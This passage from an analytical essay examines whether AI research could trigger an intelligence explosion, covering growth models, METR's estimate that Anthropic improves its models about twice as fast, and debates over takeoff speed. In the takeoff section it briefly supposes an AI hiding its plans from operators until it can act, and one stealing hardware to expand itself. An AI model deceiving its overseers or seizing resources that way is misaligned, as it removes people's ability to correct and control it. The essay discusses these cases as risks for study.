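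The result depends on how easily labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a laboratory short of chips can compensate by putting more labour into choosing which experiments to run. When it is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour eventually achieves nothing without more experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that with substitutes, r above 1 is still enough for progress to keep accelerating. With complements, this happens only if β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They find this implausible, partly because a fixed human staff could then set off an explosion without any AI.

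Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. If firms can easily substitute computing power for staff, they should have shifted strongly towards computing power, and they did. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, which favours an explosion.

They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close to the scale of the largest models, which become more expensive as those models grow. With this change the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. Under this assumption, the same spending data suggest that firms could not replace large experiments with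 labour, because firms spent a growing share of their money on these experiments even as their price rose faster than salaries.

Some evidence supports the pessimistic version. If only raw computing power mattered, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but it changed it enormously. The optimistic estimate is also fragile, since pricing computing power differently lowers it to 0.89, just below the threshold.

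But the data are poor, especially for the pessimistic version. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every firm and year. This implies that each firm could always run the same number of large experiments, so the data could not have shown firms running fewer as they became more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs took 10%.

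Chan and colleagues leave the question open. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments. AI might get better at this, but nobody knows how much better.

Even if labour and computing power are complements, progress could speed up a great deal before a shortage of computing power limits it. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought calculates the limit for a moderate case in the post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. With an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers could make software progress at most about 30 times faster. That pace, 30 years of progress in one year, would still count as an intelligence explosion on the broad definition.

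### Chips, money and the tasks that AI cannot do

The stock of chips would not stay fixed, because AI can also help design and make chips. In a simple extension of the model, the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by the chips' computing power, and these researchers improve both. Each technology has its own r, and progress accelerates if the two values add up to more than 1. If software and chips each had an r of 0.6, progress in either one alone would slow down, but progress in both together would accelerate because their combined r is 1.2.

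Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this idea to a network of research sectors. They add an economic loop, in which AI raises output and the extra output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The result holds even if some tasks are hard to automate, provided automation advances fast enough.

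Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements rather than measurements. The two chip loops are more likely to work but slower, because they depend on factories, so they would give people more warning.

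All these conditions assume that AI can do most or all of the research in at least one field. For partial automation, Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and by how much more capable AI becomes when software improves. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. With r at about 1, each extra point on a standard index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. By their rough estimate, current systems fall short of that but are getting closer.

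They also expect "growth spurts", periods of acceleration that stop by themselves. Suppose training a model takes two equally expensive steps, and AI can improve only one. Progress may accelerate for a while as the cost of that step falls, but even if the step became free, training would still cost half what it did before. The acceleration would then stop unless AI started improving the other step. Waiting for data could cause the same problem. Chan and colleagues warn that fields such as biology, which lack the automatic checks of programming and mathematics, may have to wait for slow and expensive real-world experiments.

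### How many researchers can work at once

The standard model sets no limit on how fast progress can go if there are enough researchers, and AI could supply a great many. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. An AI model produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person a working day, so the chips could do the work of roughly 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. With λ at 1.40, a thousandfold increase in labour would immediately make progress about 16,000 times faster, and software efficiency would double every 12 minutes. Chan and colleagues avoid this absurd result by starting their calculation from today's pace.

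*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that the model lacks a limit on how much research can usefully be done at once. Some experiments cannot begin until others have finished. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine their results. Only a limited number can do this productively at the same time, and raising that number itself takes research, such as Anthropic's work on teams of AI agents.

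Growth after automation depends on how fast this limit rises. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than their number but faster than software quality, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may increase the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. In Trammell's model, an r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient.

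AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since every copy can start with the same knowledge and read all the others' notes. But the copies also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Hardly anyone has studied these effects, but an experiment could measure some of them by giving increasingly large teams of agents the same problem and the same amount of time, and recording when extra agents stop helping.

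### The time each round takes

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, like water filling a bath. In reality, a better AI system contributes nothing to research until its makers have designed, trained and tested it. Ord calls the time that one round of this loop takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity by a finite date. This happens only if two conditions hold:

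1. The generation times, added together forever, come to a finite total.
2. The improvements, added together forever, exceed every limit.

If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total improvement is finite too, however large the individual improvements are. A singularity therefore requires the time per round to shrink towards zero, fast enough that the total time stays finite. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but their total still grows without limit. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years, so even improvements of the same size in every round would be enough for a singularity.

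Chalmers's speed explosion meets both conditions. In it, computing speed doubles after two years, then after one year, then after half a year. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had already modelled this in 1985.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than half a year, perhaps because a factory has to make the new chips. The first three doublings go as before, and speed is eight times the original after three and a half years. Every later doubling takes half a year. This limit prevents the singularity. After four years, when Solomonoff's series reaches infinity, speed is 16 times the original. Progress is still extremely fast, and after ten years speed is about 65,000 times the original, compared with 32 times if every doubling had taken two years.

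Generation time is easily confused with doubling time because the two are the same in Solomonoff's example. Suppose that every round takes a year, and that successive rounds multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time falls from twelve months to six, three and one and a half. A continuous model with those doubling times would reach infinity after two years. But the generation time is still one year, so after two years there have been two rounds, and A is eight times its original value.

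Chan and colleagues' worked example has a related problem. If it continued, A would reach infinity after about 19 months. The third doubling takes only 2.6 months, while a large training run can now take three months or more. To stay on schedule from then on, laboratories would have to get more than a doubling from each training run, make the runs shorter, or keep improving a model after its main training. Chan and colleagues mention the last two options but say it is unclear how far either can go.

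*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds a similar limit with a different model. Its reproduction number compares the research productivity gained from an AI improvement with the growing difficulty of further progress. When this number is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. Adding money and computing power cannot make them compound by a factor greater than this number per cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the limit is 50% every six months. Extra resources can make progress faster without changing the reproduction number, so rapid progress alone does not show that a laboratory has crossed the threshold of 1. Several laboratories that learn from one another might cross it together even if none would do so alone.

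Ord doubts that generation times can come anywhere near zero. Designing a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades, and improving the main training of a model takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but such quick loops change only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of improvements. Ord therefore expects faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, and thinks an explosion might go through these phases:

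1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall, and the growth rate climbs.
3. Generation times reach their floor. If each round still improves AI by the same percentage, growth is exponential again, but at a much faster pace.
4. AI approaches some upper limit, and the curve flattens out.

On this account, the growth rate rises only during the second phase, and a model like that of Chan and colleagues could describe that phase well while being wrong about what comes next. Measurements taken along the way would not establish whether growth was heading for a singularity. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and the pattern continued, A would be finite at every date, even though the early figures might look like the start of a singularity. Progress could also be hard to manage without accelerating continuously.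 Ord points out that if automation only made everything happen ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

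## How far AI already speeds up AI research

Any forecast of an intelligence explosion has to start from how much AI helps with AI research today. The figures for this vary enormously, even at one company. At Anthropic, AI writes more than 80% of the code, each engineer produces about eight times as much code as in 2024, staff think AI makes them about twelve times faster, and the models improve about twice as fast as they used to. All of these could be true at once, because they measure different things:

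- The share of code that AI writes can rise from 5% to 80% with little effect on research, if writing code was never what held people up.
- A researcher's productivity is how much research a person finishes in a day with AI, compared with a day without it.
- The pace of capability gains is how much better a laboratory's models get in a given time. It rises less than researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on chips.
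- Self-sustaining acceleration, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, means that AI systems are enough by themselves to accelerate progress, without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

If AI tools doubled a laboratory's pace last year but add nothing more next year, its models will keep improving twice as fast as before, but the pace will stop rising. A laboratory that speeds up every year only because it keeps buying chips does not have self-sustaining acceleration either.

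### Code and experiments at Anthropic

Much of the public data on automation comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. In May, Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into its codebase. Before the coding agent Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

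Claude also needs less help than it used to. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, it succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another instance of Claude judged which sessions succeeded, so the trend is probably more reliable than the 76% figure. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, compared with the two to three days this would normally take.

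Claude has improved most at running experiments towards a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

Anthropic also gave a team of agents the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to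 full-size models. The experiment seems to be better evidence that agents can search for a high score than that they can discover how large models behave.

Judgement is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Claude's next step to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The rise suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but the 64% figure does not show that Claude has better judgement than its users, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had made a poor choice.

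According to Anthropic, people are still better than AI at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. The company argues that research can still speed up a lot, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It also says that people may become the bottleneck if they cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

### What eight times as much code is worth

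Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much the extra code speeds up research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, such as thinking and planning experiments, their output can be modeled with Cobb-Douglas, the standard economic formula for combining two inputs. Output is then proportional to the square root of the code multiplied by the square root of the other work. If AI helps only with code, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8.

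The estimate hardly changes if code and other work are poor substitutes. In that case, researchers would spend less time coding as it got easier. To still produce eight times as much code, they would need an even larger speed-up in coding, which would free more time for other work.

The quality of the new code matters more. The table shows Kwa's estimates under three assumptions. The last column converts them into an overall pace of research, with computing power held fixed. The conversion uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which labour counts for 55% and computing power for 45%.

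| Assumption about the new code | Output per researcher | Overall pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| Each line is worth as much as before | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| AI speeds up routine code much more than critical code | 2.3 to 2.7 times | 1.6 to 1.7 times |
| The same, and AI also uses 1.8 times as many lines for the same job | 1.8 to 2.1 times | 1.4 to 1.5 times |

Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents make a researcher about 2.5 times as productive. The true figure could be lower if staff produce a lot of barely useful code, or write more code because coding has become fun. It could be higher because AI also helps with work other than coding.

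Staff give higher figures. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

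In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer with AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains why METR no longer trusts the results of that experiment. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably excluded those who gained the most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. The refusals are some evidence that AI now helps developers a great deal, but developers may also refuse because they overestimate how much it helps.

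### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the main source on how fast the models themselves are improving, which none of the evidence above measures. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study ran at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models.

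METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic had its own interests, as it was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

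The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including the unreleased internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes it hard to defend the view that there was a single jump with Mythos Preview and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Someone could still argue for that view using only the public models.

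But the confidence interval is too narrow because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways to do the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it is.

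Most of the METR team nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They relied partly on evidence they could not publish, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. If the same share applies to the estimate for all developers, which is 1.4, AI alone had raised their pace to about 1.3 times the old one.

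AI mostly helped by making it easier to try things. One researcher said staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now try far more. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff described "signs of life".

The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing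 power between capabilities and safety.

The redactions make some conclusions harder to check than others. The benchmark result has a published figure and a range, but METR's reasons for the 80% are missing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights another finding, that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This would be important evidence about the growth models, but readers can't check METR's reasons for it either.

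Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

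The estimate applies to one company because other laboratories have not allowed a comparable study. METR's tests of public models provide some broader support. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

### Working backwards from a doubled pace

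Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that a doubled pace means researchers themselves have become far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets there in three steps:

1. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
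2. Better software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so by four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, the same pace needs still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Cotra's ten times refers to researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside, not to ten times as many people, who would get in one another's way. Ten times is much more than the 3.5 times that would double the pace under Greenblatt's formula, mainly because that formula covers only research progress. Cotra also counts the training compute that AI research does not speed up, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

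Cotra notes that the result fits the estimates of Anthropic staff, who in October put their own speed-up at about 12 times on average. But those estimates came from emoji reactions to informal Slack polls, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. Given the 2025 trial, such agreement should not count for much. Cotra's calculation also assumes that AI has doubled the pace. If AI has raised it only 1.3 times, the same reasoning gives a much smaller number.

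According to Cotra, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the speed-up compounds. This depends on each improvement in AI speeding up researchers enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of further progress. As that difficulty grows, researchers need more and more help from AI just to keep the new pace.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at a 15% gain in research productivity for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate from AI engineers' reports of their own speed that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, or about 60% of the threshold.

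Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, thinks the loop is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) uses Cunningham and colleagues' model to calculate that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The model multiplies the returns to research effort (r) by two other inputs, and a low value for any of the three weakens the loop, so two people can use the same model and disagree widely.

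Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and is superhuman at some narrow tasks. He argues that impressive numbers lead to smaller gains in actual progress, because benchmarks are easier than real research, ideas get harder to find, and laboratories need exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace. Better AI may therefore be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. Anthropic's figures fit this pattern rather well, since eight times as much code led to perhaps 2.5 times as much research per person and an even smaller gain in overall pace.

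A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. At 60% strength, each improvement in software leads to a further 0.6 of an improvement, then 0.36 more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times the original improvement. In a simple version of the model, where staff and chips keep growing at their old rates, the long-run pace also rises to 2.5 times its old level. At 10% to 20% strength, it rises to only 1.1 to 1.25 times. METR's figures imply 1.3 to 1.7 times, which is between these results. This suggests that Naam's estimate is somewhat too low, but not that the loop has crossed the threshold. The comparison is rough, because a sudden improvement in AI tools can temporarily raise the pace by more than its long-run effect.

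Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, weakens any claim that progress has not sped up at all, but it does not refute Naam's claim about a runaway process, because Anthropic's staff and computing power kept growing throughout. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the explanation for the speedup, not growth itself. A test of self-sustaining acceleration would have to show progress speeding up with no growth in people or chips, and no laboratory has tried to operate that way.

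The better reply to Naam is that the inputs are uncertain and changing. Published estimates of how fast AI software improves range from about threefold to tenfold a year. Because r is a ratio of growth rates, tenfold growth would make it about twice as large as threefold growth would, which could put Cunningham and colleagues' result above the threshold if nothing else changed. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the productivity gain per point has been increasing recently. There is no public data on how much computing power laboratories use to run AI for research. Naam agrees that better data is needed, and says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

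Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be narrow. AI research needs skill at optimising code and algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress in these skills could accelerate while progress in more economically valuable abilities does not, for instance because useful data on other tasks is scarce. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so we can't use it to tell whether an acceleration is narrow or broad.

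### What AI researchers expect

Many specialists took the feedback loop seriously before most of this evidence existed. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at the leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked at other companies or nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

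Seventeen participants described roughly the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole research cycles. One professor said that at that last stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people from the process. The participants disagreed about how quickly this would happen, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were.

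The sample doesn't represent AI researchers in general, because Field and colleagues found many of the 182 people they invited through papers and workshops on self-improvement or through recommendations from earlier participants. Researchers who consider the subject silly also had little reason to reply. The split between the views of company and university researchers is hard to interpret too, since company researchers see results that others don't, but have more reason to believe in what their employers are building.

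Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable systems for internal or government use. If they are right, outsiders will find it harder to follow the feedback loop as it gets stronger. METR's estimate already depends partly on models that the public has never used.

### The first two premises

Premise (1), that people will build machines able to do AI research, now looks likely. AI systems already write most of Anthropic's code and run many experiments better than people can. They do not yet choose research directions well enough to work alone, and more training of the present kind may not give them this ability. But they are getting better at it, and companies are working hard to improve it. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said the company plans to build automated researchers.

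The evidence for premise (2) is weaker. AI's work feeds back into AI development, and at one company it has probably raised the pace by between a third and three-quarters. This is a large effect for a technology to have on its own development, but much smaller than the tenfold speed-up in some of the growth models. Nobody has shown that this feedback loop would keep accelerating by itself, and the best available calculations suggest that in 2026 it would not.

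However, premise (2) does not strictly require that. Laboratories are still adding chips, and Kwa points out that computing power is tripling every year. If it grew eightfold in two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, Greenblatt's formula would give 5.1 times as much effective research effort. Harder problems would offset some of that increase, but progress could still speed up sharply for as long as companies could pay for the chips.

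## Why an explosion would be dangerous: speed, concentration and goals

If AI research sped up tenfold and brought ten years of medical progress in one year, few people would call that a catastrophe. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued for an unusually abrupt explosion but added in a footnote that it could be good or bad, depending on the AI's goals. Chan and colleagues also expect benefits, but they worry that society might not adapt in time, that people might lose control of the systems, and that whoever has the best systems might become too powerful for anyone to check. The danger therefore depends on the speed of the takeoff, how many actors share in it, and the systems' goals.

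### Slow and fast takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom calls it slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group as *Superintelligence 29*, gives the formula behind Bostrom's forecast:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

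Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects optimisation power to grow when AI reaches human level and attracts investment. It would grow faster still after the "crossover", the point at which the system does most of the work of improving itself. He thinks recalcitrance will probably fall, and concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one.

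The notes give a reason to doubt that crossover would come soon. Suppose Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time searching. They would save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement would arrive only 1.0005 times as fast. Bostrom also suggests that a new human-level AI could improve quickly by reading the whole internet. A commenter on the notes asked why it would not have done so already, on the way to human level. The commenter guessed well, since developers now train models on much of the internet from the start.

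Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, proposed a different test in 2018. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than any growth in world output in living memory. Bostrom would call it moderate. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for past cases in which world output doubled over some period before it had doubled over a period four times as long. It found that this seems to have happened only between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely also between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

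### Christiano's case for a continuous takeoff

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build one that is slightly worse, because developers want useful systems and will spend heavily to get them. If an AI that could take over the world were worth building, then six months earlier it would have been worth spending half as much to build one that could only transform the world. He therefore expected 50% annual growth some years before 100% growth, and AI that is mediocre at improving AI before AI that is great at it.

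People who expect a fast takeoff often cite the gap between chimpanzees and humans as evidence that a small change in brain design can produce an enormous jump in ability. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building technology, whereas AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so the usefulness of AI should rise more smoothly.

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that gradual causes often have abrupt effects. For example, nobody with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas built a company worth a tenth as much as Amazon. Similarly, an AI that can hide 95% of its plans from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide all of them before acting, so a small improvement in its abilities could abruptly change its behavior.

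The best example of this is in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper. In the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k was the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. The reaction levels off if k is below 1 and keeps growing if k is above 1. Fermi raised k to 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons came late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same k, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood this beforehand, raised k in small steps and shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. AI developers have no comparable theory, and estimates of r, which plays a similar role for AI research, lie on both sides of 1.

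But Fermi's reactor also shows that growth past a threshold need not be sudden. Delayed neutrons slowed the reactor, and the time it takes to train each new model slows an AI explosion in much the same way. As long as training takes months, a loop slightly above the threshold will take months to double too.

A continuous takeoff could still be frightening. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is also continuous. The essay discusses Tom Davidson's forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

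World output is also an unreliable gauge of how fast AI is developing. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could develop slowly but have little effect on the economy until near the end. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output and that amount quadruples every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. After almost three years, world output starts to double within a single year, although it has risen by only about two-thirds over the previous four. This counts as a fast takeoff on Christiano's test, even though AI output grew at a constant rate. If AI output had only tripled each year, the takeoff would have counted as slow.

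Inside the laboratories, events so far look more like Christiano's picture. AI was a mediocre research assistant before it was a good one, and its contribution at Anthropic grew over many months. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found no convincing argument for expecting larger jumps in AI than in other technologies (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks). *AGI is not a milestone* goes further, arguing that no single threshold of ability has special significance. But world output is not yet growing at anything like 19% a year. A takeoff could be gradual for the people who build the systems and still surprise almost everyone else.

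### Time to notice and repair

Suppose a new model has a fault that researchers need six months to understand and fix. At today's pace, its developers would build perhaps one or two more models in that time. If progress were ten times faster, they would make the equivalent of five years of today's progress before the fault was fixed, and the faulty systems might do much of that work.

In a slow takeoff, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, people could test systems slightly below human level, see how they respond, and bring in governments, instead of having to get everything right beforehand. A fast takeoff would give little warning, so safety methods would have to work on systems unlike any that researchers had studied. This difference seems to be the best reason to value time during a takeoff more than time before it, as *Short timelines and slow, continuous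 takeoff as the safest path to AGI* does.

A slow takeoff also has a drawback, because many companies and states would take part and no single one could decide the outcome. Some would probably release unsafe systems, and the makers of safer ones would have to compete with them. If safety makes a system less capable, staying competitive could be harder than building one safe system before anyone builds an unsafe one.

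### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the runaway project

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 about whether a single project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. They debated the question again in person in June 2011. MIRI published the blog exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" is the sound of something taking off).

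Yudkowsky later sorted the possibilities by the returns on improving a mind, using k as a metaphor:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Each gain takes exponentially more computing power, and millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one.
- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI speeds up the whole economy, but no single system contributes more than a tiny part of the progress.
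- In an "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1. The first system that can keep improving itself rewrites its software and buys or steals more hardware. It then solves the problem of predicting protein structures, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, and uses them to build tiny factories.

Yudkowsky attributed the combustion view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. Hanson predicted that the world economy would double somewhere between once a month and once a year, but that many firms would share in the growth, as they do now.

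Yudkowsky drew his evidence for an intelligence explosion from evolution and history. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better minds do not seem to become exponentially harder to produce. People invented farming, science and computers but could not use these inventions to enlarge or speed up their brains. An AI could use its inventions to expand or speed up its own mind, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than ours.

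Hanson asked why the same reasoning did not apply to other tools that help make better tools. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had planned to use computers to keep improving the work of the people who improved computers, but his project did not outgrow the world economy. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools left their users' brains unchanged. That is a real difference, but it does not explain why one AI project would keep its improvements to itself.

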